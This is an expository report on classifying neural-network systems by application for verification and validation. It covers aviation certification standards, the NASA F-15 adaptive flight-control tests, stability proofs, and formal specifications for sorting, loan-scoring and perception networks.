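# Classifying neural network systems by application for verification and validation

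## What verification and validation ask of a class of neural networks

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use them, or propose to use them, for work in which a mistake can injure people, such as reading runway signs, warning pilots of a collision, examining X-rays, and driving cars. Before such a system enters service, its makers have to show that it is safe enough, but the established methods for showing this were developed for hand-written software and fit networks badly. One response has been to sort neural network systems into a few application classes, which group systems by their use, in the hope that the same checks will work for every system in a class.

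### Trained networks and the vocabulary of checking

A network consists of simple units, called nodes, arranged in layers. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), from a joint project of aircraft makers, avionics suppliers, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows a small example with three inputs, three inner layers of six nodes and two outputs. Every node takes input from all the nodes in the layer before it, so this network has 102 weights, while networks that interpret camera images have millions or billions.

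An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than an engineer choosing them. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a score for how wrong the outputs were) and adjusts the weights to lower it. Once the network is in service, its weights stay fixed if it is frozen and keep changing if it is adaptive.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the intended use in its real setting. Suppose a specification demands that a runway-sign reader identify 99 percent of the signs in a test set, and it does. That is a success in verification. If whoever wrote the specification forgot about signs at night, validation is where the omission ought to come out. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data that help them choose among candidate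 models. That is a different thing.)

Verification and validation both serve assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. The standard is acceptable safety because no system is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that context.

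### Where software practice stops working

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to write down what the software must do and refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They must also maintain links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the reason it is there. The tests must exercise the code to a stated degree. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines 100 percent statement coverage as running every statement at least once. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no requirements-based test reaches is suspect because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

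Developers express much of what they require of a neural network through data. Nobody has a complete written specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply labelled pictures. The National Academies describe a learning component's training examples as its specification, one that will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly between the examples, which it may not do. In one well-known demonstration, changes too small for the eye to notice led the image network AlexNet to label a school bus an ostrich. Robustness, which AlexNet lacked in this case, is the property that small changes to an input do not change the output beyond a stated limit.

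The weights are no easier to review. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map trained weights to particular functions of the network. An engineer can read all 102 weights of the toy example without learning which requirement any of them serves.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but nearly worthless, because the code is short, repetitive arithmetic and the network's behaviour depends on the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100 percent code coverage. According to *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), one test satisfies MC/DC if the activation function is a smooth curve, because the code then contains no branches. If every node does contain a branch,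 the paper describes MC/DC as intractable, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The toy example's 18 inner nodes allow 262,144 on-off patterns.

In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) already described neural networks as systems that do not fit the prevailing ways of developing and certifying software.

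### The limit of testing

An obvious alternative is to ignore the insides and test the network until everyone is satisfied. Simple statistics show how far this can go. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

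For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, three thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand. The method works well for modest targets, and engineers have used such random testing on the protection system of a nuclear reactor.

Safety-critical aviation systems have target failure rates near one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would each need about 34 years.

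Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. They took a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would wait on average ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single failure. Fast testing shortens the wait for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. But a digital flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help either. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the software met the target,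 and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

This calculation understates how much testing neural networks need. It assumes that test conditions occur as often as they will in service and that trials are independent, but successive video frames are nearly the same trial repeated. Retraining also changes the weights, so earlier failure-free hours no longer strictly apply. Neural networks also start with error rates far above those required. The National Academies contrast the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with required failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because a wrong answer on one image need not cause the whole system to fail, but that difference is not enough to close the gap.

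Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, though, which aircraft already rely on. Redman and colleagues explain that aircraft safety assessments avoid the problem by assigning no failure rate to software. Assessors instead assume that a sufficiently rigorous development process, with traced requirements and inspected code, leaves no design error serious enough to matter. Neural networks undermine this assumption because they lack the evidence that stood in for testing, and testing cannot replace that evidence.

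Other kinds of evidence are available only for some uses. Redman and colleagues describe Reluplex, an algorithm that can mathematically prove properties of a network. It worked on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 inner nodes, but it requires too much computation for networks that take in whole images. They also describe monitors that watch a network and hand over to a conventional backup when it approaches an unsafe state. This works where conventional equipment could also do the job, perhaps less efficiently, but it is much harder where nothing else can do what the network does. Where learning only tunes the settings of a conventional controller, engineers can check the finished controller by conventional means. The available evidence therefore depends on what the network is for, which is the best argument for classifying networks by application.

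### The precedent: grading by consequence

Safety engineering already classifies systems by criticality, meaning how severe the consequences are if a function fails. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at an intersection might be SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight control might be SIL 4. Aviation uses design assurance levels, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). Analysts assign a level by listing the ways a function could fail and judging the consequences. They also consider how the system is arranged, so a component with an independent backup may receive a different level from one without.

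The level then sets the rigour of development. DO-178C has 43 verification objectives. In the three tables that deal with design, code and the adequacy of the tests, only three objectives apply at level D. The standard accepts very different styles of development and leaves developers largely free to choose how they meet the objectives. Integrity and assurance levels therefore determine how much evidence is needed but specify little about what kind. A network that processes camera images and one that moves control surfaces could both be assigned level A, although hardly any test would suit both.

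Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a frozen network can satisfy every objective at level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for those, so the problem of tracing weights doesn't arise. The argument seems right, but it works because level D has fewer requirements, and it leaves the network no better understood. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach up to level C, where objectives for low-level requirements do apply, and finds that tracing is practically infeasible and that no relevant measure of test coverage exists. The paper notes that guidance from the European aviation regulator has no counterpart to these objectives, which suggests that they should be replaced.

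Standards bodies are drafting the replacement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard for machine learning in aviation. The first issue covers only frozen networks that learned from labelled examples, at level C and below, so its scope depends on both consequence grade and the kind of technology. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Outside aviation, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds a label for whether known methods can assure the AI technology.

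### Five tests for a classification

"Canonical application class" is not a settled term, and no agreed list of such classes exists. Existing groupings use different criteria. Dmitriev and colleagues list airborne uses by function, including object detection, control, trajectory prediction and fault diagnosis. *Application Domains*, from VeriVITAL, the research group behind a network verification tool, groups applications by sector and pairs problems with verification approaches. Aviation has an official taxonomy of AI, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), but it explicitly states that it is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

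No standard supplies a way of judging these schemes against each other either. The sections that follow therefore use five tests of their own.

1. Does every system fall in a class? If not, some systems have no route to approval, or their makers squeeze them into the nearest class. A cockpit assistant that listens to radio calls and also watches the runway belongs to neither a speech class nor a vision class.
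2. Would two assessors choose the same class? Many labels turn on a judgement, such as how heavily a pilot relies on a display. A developer has every reason to argue for the label that brings less work.
3. Does the class settle what evidence its members need? A label that leads to "appropriate testing" has settled nothing. A useful one tells the developer what to measure or prove, and how much of it is enough.
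4. Do its members fail in similar ways, so that experience transfers? Engineers found that one image classifier told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The finding is useful for other image classifiers, whose testers can alter backgrounds and see whether the answers change. It is of little use for a learned flight controller, where the worry is instability.
5. Does the class survive a change of use? The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that train on data from a university hospital and then perform worse among the patients of a different hospital. The software would carry the same label in both places, while the evidence behind the label holds only in the first. Part of the remedy is to state an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and to tie the class to it.

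Design assurance levels do well on the first test because every function has some worst consequence, even if that is no effect. They do tolerably on the second, since the hazard analysis follows a published method, but two analysts who assume different backups can arrive at different levels. They handle a change of use well, because moving a function from an advisory display into flight control requires a new hazard analysis and usually results in a higher level. They are weak on the third test because they set how much evidence is needed but not what kind, and they do not address the fourth.

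Application classes could do better on those two requirements, but would probably do worse on the others. A narrow class, such as frozen collision-avoidance networks with five numerical inputs, can have precise evidence and members that fail in similar ways, but covering the field would take a great many such classes. A broad class such as "perception" would include nearly every camera system, but also failures that have little in common.

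## Networks that stay fixed and networks that keep learning

The oldest classification in this field comes from *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), written as guidance for NASA. It separates pre-trained networks from online learning networks, which this report calls frozen and adaptive networks. The paper separates them because engineers can compute a frozen network's output for any input before the first flight, but an adaptive network's output also depends on everything that has happened in flight so far.

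### Two kinds of network on one F-15

Mackall and colleagues had in mind a modified F-15 on which NASA tested its Intelligent Flight Control System. In the preceding 30 years, at least ten aircraft had major flight-control failures, and more than 1,100 people had died. NASA wanted a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

Such a controller requires numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly one degree of tail deflection pitches the nose at a given speed and altitude. Engineers call these numbers stability and control derivatives and normally store them in large tables. On the F-15, a frozen network replaced the tables. It calculated the derivatives from the aircraft's speed, its altitude, the angles at which it met the air, and the positions of its control surfaces.

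The tables came from wind-tunnel data for an intact aircraft, so a jammed tail makes them wrong. A separate program therefore estimated some of the derivatives from measurements in flight. An adaptive network learned how far these estimates differed from the frozen network's values and stored the differences by flight condition. The controller was to add these differences to the frozen network's values, so that it would have reasonable values from take-off and corrections wherever the real aircraft departed from them.

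The first flights, in 1999, used only the frozen network, and the aircraft's pitch handling was worse than it should have been. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until the flights were over. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to test the adaptive part.

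In the summer of 2003 the team flew both networks but recorded the adaptive one's corrections without passing them to the controller. In two automated manoeuvres, the estimated correction to one important derivative (the pitching moment caused by the angle of attack) was 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the baseline value. Other estimates were less repeatable, and one went from 0.0017 to 0.0030. When engineers put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted pitch handling improved by a full grade. These results are encouraging, but the flights could not show whether learning and control would disturb each other, the hardest part of the problem, because the corrections were disconnected.

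### Checking a fixed function

The F-15 guidance includes a sample specification for the frozen network, and most of it resembles the testing of a numerical table. The network consists of small sub-networks with three to five inputs each. Testers run it on data that were not used in training and that cover the full range of every input. No derivative may be wrong by more than 15 percent, and the average error must be below 5 percent. Testers also check for unexpected jumps between the points of the original table and confirm that the weights were not altered during loading into the aircraft.

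Two further provisions cover inputs outside the tested conditions and errors by the network. Software resets any input beyond the trained range to the nearest limit, so a speed of Mach 1.8 enters the network as Mach 1.6. This keeps the network from running on untested inputs, though its output at Mach 1.8 is only the output for Mach 1.6. To set the permitted error by what the controller can tolerate, engineers double and halve three of the main derivatives and check that the aircraft still flies acceptably.

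All of these checks depend on the network giving the same output for the same input. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in its glossary that a frozen model may be deterministic if it runs on suitable hardware. Frozen weights alone are not quite enough. The F-15 network also had no loops feeding earlier outputs back in, so its outputs depended only on its current inputs.

Testing the network against its data would not have caught the nozzle mistake, because the data described a different aircraft. The network could pass verification by meeting its accuracy requirement and still fail validation because it was unfit for the aircraft that carried it. Freezing the weights only kept the mistake the same on every flight, which probably made it easier to diagnose.

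### A stability proof with one weight

An adaptive network needs a different kind of evidence, which must cover every set of weights the network might reach in flight, even though nobody can list them in advance. Engineers usually use a Lyapunov proof. They define a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be, then prove that the learning rule reduces this quantity at every step, so the weights cannot grow without limit.

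A network with a single weight *w* is enough to show the method. Suppose *w* is the network's estimate of how strongly the tail pitches the aircraft. The estimate is 5, which was right until damage cut the true value to 2. At each step the tail moves by one degree, the network predicts a response of *w*, and the sensors measure 2. The learning rule then corrects *w* by some multiple *g* of the error:

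new *w* = *w* − *g*(*w* − 2)

Now let *V* = (*w* − 2)². This quantity is zero when the estimate is right, positive when it is wrong, and larger the further off it is. Subtracting 2 from both sides of the learning rule and squaring gives

new *V* = (1 − *g*)² *V*

so *V* shrinks at every step as long as *g* lies between 0 and 2. With *g* = 0.5, the estimate goes from 5 to 3.5 to 2.75, and *V* falls from 9 to 2.25 to about 0.56. With *g* = 2.5, every correction overshoots. The estimate goes from 5 to −2.5 to 8.75, and *V* climbs from 9 to about 20 and then 46. The proof has turned a vague worry about learning into a limit on one number, which a reviewer can check. Mackall and colleagues list the same conditions for the F-15: the function must be smooth, zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, unbounded far away, and smaller after each step.

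A proof of this kind holds only under its assumptions. If the tail never moves, there is no error to learn from and the estimate stays at 5. Delay is more dangerous, because it lowers the largest safe value of *g*. If each correction uses an error four steps old, that limit drops from 2 to about 0.35, and the setting of 0.5 that worked well above produces growing swings.

### The adaptive networks in flight

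In 2006 NASA flew a second design in a closed loop, meaning that the networks' outputs moved the aircraft and so changed the networks' next inputs. A conventional controller provided most of the control, and three small adaptive networks, with 23 weights in total, added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. Eighty times a second, the learning rule adjusted the weights according to the difference between the aircraft's actual motion and the desired motion computed by a reference model.

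This design came with a Lyapunov proof. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the proof guarantees bounded tracking error and weights. This result is weaker than the one in the example, where the error goes to zero, because a bounded error can still be too large for the pilot.

The team therefore added its own limits. It capped the size of each weight and gave each learning signal a dead zone, a range of small errors that the learning rule ignored, so that the networks would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. Engineers set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they observed in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. Safety monitors ran on the flight-critical processor, separate from the research processor that did the learning. The first design also had a monitor, which combined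 the derivatives into check values, compared these with a stored table and switched the system to a lower mode if the mismatch was large or persistent. Engineers can verify a monitor like this by ordinary methods because it doesn't learn.

The first test made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) responded to the angle of attack. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to losing stability. At the largest disturbance flown both with and without adaptation, the amplification in the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 18 percent without adaptation before control became unstable, and by about 44 percent with it. Adaptation also raised the phase margin, the extra lag the loop can tolerate, from 17 to 46 degrees. This is good evidence that the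 networks helped with this kind of failure.

However, the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre at that disturbance, they kept changing, and one reached its limit. As a result, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the amplification also rose, which reduced a different stability margin and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule reduced tracking error without accounting for stability margins. Standard margin calculations assume a system that doesn't change, so Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values to make them, and the best figures on the adaptive controller's safety therefore describe it with fixed weights.

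In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report worse results when the team simulated a jam in one half of the horizontal tail. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. With adaptation, one pilot gave the sideways control a 7 for two of the three jam positions, after rating the same task 4 and 3 without it. He had experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

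Because there were only 23 weights, engineers could trace the cause. One weight in the pitch network had distorted the roll response, and a larger value of a weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so this safeguard against needless learning kept the roll weight from reaching that value.

Without adaptation, small-scale handling was practically the same for all three jam positions. With adaptation, the aircraft rolled normally in some flights and strangely in others, because the weights had ended up at different values. This is the central difficulty with testing adaptive networks, since a good flight is evidence only about the weights on that flight. The ratings need some caution because there were only two pilots, and one of them improved from a 5 to a 3 on the same failure, without adaptation,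 after practising.

Burken and colleagues found a deeper fault in the design. One network input came from nearly the same error signal that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of four or five steps between the networks and the flight computer made errors last longer, so the weight grew further and caused oscillations, which produced more error. Their revised controller removed the input and simplified the dead zones, and they report a significant improvement over both the earlier version and the controller without adaptation. The proof of bounded error also covered the earlier version, which had made handling worse, so a certifier who asked only for a proof would have accepted that version.

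### What the FAA study concluded

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study of whether existing software rules could cover adaptive systems. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes the study's two phases. In the first, NASA's Langley centre surveyed the technology and its safety problems. In the second, the avionics maker Honeywell compared one example system with every objective in DO-178C. At the time, industrial plants and missiles already used adaptive systems, but civil aircraft did not.

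Wilkinson and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind all of the existing rules, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. They mainly conclude that adaptive systems vary too much for anyone to readily determine how the DO-178C objectives apply to them in general, but that it is possible to do so for a specific system. They also recommend starting with the whole system, and identify extra system-level objectives that may be necessary before anyone can verify the software adequately.

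This finding is rather discouraging for a classification. A certifier can tell from the label "adaptive" that the normal argument is incomplete, but has to examine the particular system to find out how to complete it.

### Learned AI, learning AI and the draft standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps this distinction but uses the terms learned AI, for systems that are static in service, and learning AI, for systems that continue to change in service. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although it wants new methods for showing compliance. It considers qualifying each version of a learning AI system impossible, so assurance has to address the learning itself. It treats such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

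That research is unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance, which checks a system while it operates, and recommends new AI-specific standards and further work on real-time monitoring.

The first issue of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, avoids the difficulty by covering only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, at level C and below. In August 2025 the two organizations were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. The target is now the end of 2026.

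The standard does not cover all frozen networks. NASA's 2002 definitions combined whether a network learns from a teacher with whether it changes in service, but these are separate questions. A controller can learn by reinforcement, through rewards for good results in a simulator, and then have its weights frozen. Such a controller counts as learned AI under the FAA's definition, but the first issue of the standard does not cover it. A later issue is to include reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE's analysis of what is missing is due in June 2027. An airliner version of the F-15's frozen network would probably be excluded too, because its errors would feed directly into flight control and the hazard assessment would likely require level A or B.

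### A frozen network that changes every month

The maker of a network that reads runway signs might collect images from the fleet, retrain the network every month and send out new weights. The network would stay fixed during each flight, but each aircraft would use twelve different networks over a year.

Under the FAA roadmap this is learned AI, and every version needs its own assurance. The FAA sees an advantage in such updates because data from service can reveal faults quickly, but it notes that the need for assurance limits how often a maker can release them. Suppose the maker has to show, from service experience, that dangerous misreadings occur less than once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous misreading. A month has about 730 hours, so roughly 410 aircraft would have to fly day and night to gather enough evidence about one version before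 the next replaced it. The maker would have to rely mainly on tests that run quickly on the ground, such as a fixed set of images that every version must pass and a comparison of old and new outputs.

Monthly retraining can also bring back the feedback that makes adaptive networks difficult. If the aircraft saves an image only when the network detects a sign, the signs it misses never enter the training data. The next version cannot learn them and may miss more of the same kind. Each cycle of this closed loop takes a month instead of an eightieth of a second, and checking each version by itself could easily fail to detect it.

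A network that is retrained between flights can still reasonably be called "frozen" if someone completes the assurance of each version before it flies. If the maker automated the whole process and cut the interval between versions to an hour, no reviewer could keep up. The evidence would then have to cover the retraining process, and the system would count as adaptive for certification purposes, even though its weights never changed during a flight.

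### Different evidence under the same label

Where assurance keeps pace, evidence gathered before service still describes a frozen network in service, provided that the aircraft stays within the conditions the evidence covered. The fact that a network is frozen does not determine what that evidence should consist of. The F-15's frozen network had a handful of inputs and a table with an answer for every point, so a limit of 15 percent error had a clear meaning. A network that reads signs may take in a million pixels, and no table lists the right answer for every possible image. Engineers also cannot double and halve that network's error to see what the aircraft will tolerate.

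Adaptive networks vary as much as fixed ones, and some are easier to understand than a fixed network. When a pilot complained about the F-15's roll response, engineers could identify the weight responsible, which the developers of a fixed image network could seldom do after it misread a sign.

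## Four uses of deep networks proposed for formal specification

Before choosing evidence for a network, a certifier has to know what the evidence should show. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by surveying formal specifications, which are requirements written precisely enough for an algorithm to check. A formal verification tool needs a specification, a model of the system and a model of its surroundings. It searches for a proof that the specification holds or a counterexample.

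The survey describes four uses of deep networks, which have many layers. In perception, a network interprets sensor data for a larger closed-loop system, such as a car in which a network detects obstacles in camera images and a separate controller brakes. In end-to-end control, one network turns sensor data directly into steering or braking, as in an experimental self-driving car from Nvidia. In open-loop decisions, such as approving loans, the network is the whole system and its outputs do not affect its next inputs. In the fourth use, a network performs a task usually done by an ordinary program, such as sorting a list.

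These uses differ mainly in how much of the desired behaviour anyone can write down.

### Sorting a list

Programmers have long specified programs by a precondition *P* on the input and a postcondition *Q* that relates the output to the input. For a network *f*, this becomes

for all *x*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where ⇒ means "implies". For a sorting network, *P* requires *x* to be a list of, say, three numbers. *Q* requires the outputs to be in ascending order and to be the same numbers as the inputs. Both halves of *Q* are necessary. Given (3, 1, 2), a network that always returns (0, 0, 0) gets the order right but loses the numbers, and one that returns its input unchanged keeps the numbers but not the order.

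This specification is complete, because any network that satisfies it sorts correctly. It is also built from linear inequalities. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that an algorithm can decide whether a network satisfies any such specification, if the network's only activation function turns negative values into zero. The check may require a lot of computation, however, because Bollig's sorting formula lists every possible rearrangement of the inputs, and ten numbers have 3,628,800 of them.

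Networks that act as programs therefore have the best specifications, but they are also the least necessary, since conventional sorting programs already exist.

### Deciding on loans

Nobody has a formula for who deserves a loan, but lenders can write down parts of the answer. One part is monotonicity: an applicant who is better off in some respect, and no worse off in any other, should not do worse. Seshia and colleagues write it as

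for all *x*₁, *x*₂: *x*₁ ⪯ *x*₂ ⇒ *f*(*x*₁) ⪯ *f*(*x*₂)

where *x*₁ ⪯ *x*₂ means that the second applicant is at least as well off on every count. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes conditions like this on credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

Two of Bollig's example networks are small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs and three inner nodes. Suppose a lender used them to score applicants by income *a* and savings *b*, in tens of thousands of dollars. Let [*z*]₊ stand for *z* if it is positive and for zero otherwise, which is what each inner node computes. One network is

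score = [*a* − *b*]₊ + [*b*]₊ − [−*b*]₊

The last two terms always add up to *b*, so the score is simply the larger of *a* and *b*. Raising either input can never lower it, and the network is monotone. The other network has less tidy weights:

score = 0.24[0.33*a* + 0.2*b*]₊ + 0.84[−0.1*a* + 1.13*b*]₊ + 0.97[1.03*a* − 1.03*b*]₊ + 0.07

It also seems to return roughly the larger input. For an income of 4 and savings of 9, the brackets are 3.12, 9.77 and 0, and the score is 9.0256. If the income rises to 5, the brackets become 3.45, 9.67 and 0, and the score falls to 9.0208. With a cut-off of 9.023, the lender would approve the applicant with the lower income and refuse the other.

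This follows from the weights. While savings exceed income, the last bracket is zero, so each extra unit of income adds 0.24 × 0.33 = 0.0792 to the score through one node and subtracts 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084 through another, a net drop of 0.0048. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a small drop, especially since a tester has to compare pairs of applicants to see it.

A complete check has to cover every on-off pattern of the nodes, which is easy with three nodes but not with many. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, and no known method is fast in every case. Lenders can avoid the check by building monotonicity into the model, for instance by forbidding negative weights. Forbidding them is stricter than necessary, because the network that returns the larger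 input has negative weights and is still monotone. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes decision trees with built-in monotonicity as the de facto standard in credit modelling.

Monotonicity is still a weak requirement, since a network that refuses everyone satisfies it. Lenders may also require fairness, but Seshia and colleagues list several definitions of it. Under demographic parity, the chance of approval must not depend on a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. Under counterfactual fairness, an applicant must receive the same decision as if that attribute had been different. A lender who approves strictly by income satisfies monotonicity but violates demographic parity if the groups have different incomes. Knowing that a network decides on loans is not enough to choose between such requirements.

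### Recognising a pedestrian

Perception is the hard case for formal specification because nobody can write a formal definition of "pedestrian" over pixels. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels consists of 393,216 numbers, and the definition would have to pick out every combination that shows a person, including a child, a wheelchair user and someone partly behind a van. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network.

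Researchers have mostly specified robustness instead. For one image *x*, local robustness is

for all *δ*: size(*δ*) < *β* ⇒ *f*(*x* + *δ*) ∉ *T*(*x*)

Here *δ* is a change to the pixels, *β* is a limit on its size, and *T*(*x*) is the set of wrong answers for that image. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine learning, notes that research has mostly focused on a narrow set of properties, most notably this one.

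Local robustness would rule out errors like classifying a school bus as an ostrich after an imperceptible change to the image, at least near the images checked. But someone has to supply the right answer for each *x*, and the guarantee covers only changes up to *β*. It would not cover a pedestrian taking one step to the left, which changes thousands of pixels by far more than *β*.

Requiring robustness around every possible image is too strict. Any network that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and two nearly identical images on either side of it get different answers. Every useful classifier therefore violates the strict form of global robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, mention a relaxed version that tolerates such behaviour close to the boundary. They add that a specification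 should cover only the images a network will meet in operation, and that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of those either.

Another approach is to state requirements in terms of visible features. *RBT4DNN* (2025) does this for testing, with a glossary of terms such as "feathers" and "has a beak". This makes requirements readable, but a person or program must still judge whether an image contains feathers, which is a perception problem, though a smaller one.

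Seshia and colleagues instead place the requirement on the whole car. For automatic emergency braking they write it in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ]

The G means "at every moment", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. If Δ is 2 metres, a car that is still moving when it is 1.8 metres from a barrier violates the requirement. The requirement does not involve pixels, and engineers can measure both motion and distance with instruments.

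Even a requirement this clear needs validation, because a car that never moves would satisfy it, and so would a car that brakes hard for every shadow.

### From the car back to the network

The braking requirement does not determine how accurate the camera network must be, because the same error rate can delay braking by different distances. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its network processes 20 images per second, so the car covers one metre between images. Over 400 images, the network misses a pedestrian 20 times, an error rate of 5 percent. Each miss delays braking by about a metre if the misses are spread out, but the car travels 20 metres without reacting if they come in a row.

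Robustness has the same weakness, because not every misclassification affects the car's safety. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level requirements, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples rather than as a specification for the network.

For networks whose inputs are physical quantities, the gap is easier to close. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, present a specification language of that name and divide the proof into three steps:

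1. If the controller satisfies some condition in physical units, the whole system is safe.
2. If the network satisfies a matching condition on its own rescaled inputs and outputs, the controller satisfies the physical one.
3. The trained network satisfies the rescaled condition.

Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading *s*₁ and the previous reading *s*₀, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change *c* in the car's sideways velocity.

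Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the car's true positions at those two moments. If neither wind nor steering changed, the car would repeat its last movement and arrive at 2*p*₁ − *p*₀. The steering adds *c*, and the wind shifts the result by at most 1. Using the readings in place of the true positions introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Now suppose that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network guarantees

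|*c* + 2*s*₁ − *s*₀| < 1.25

Then the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading will be within 3.25 metres, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The network's inputs, however, are positions rescaled from metres to values between 0 and 1. A position of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the condition becomes a pair of inequalities that are hard to recognise as a statement about the road. An engineer who changed the scaling but not these numbers could prove something irrelevant. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions. With Vehicle, engineers write the condition once, in metres. The software translates it for a network verifier called Marabou and for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line. It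 also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

The crosswind proof covers a drive of any length, whereas automated tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually give guarantees only for a limited time. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues have since connected Vehicle to four proof assistants and proved a medical device safe over unlimited time (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, 2026).

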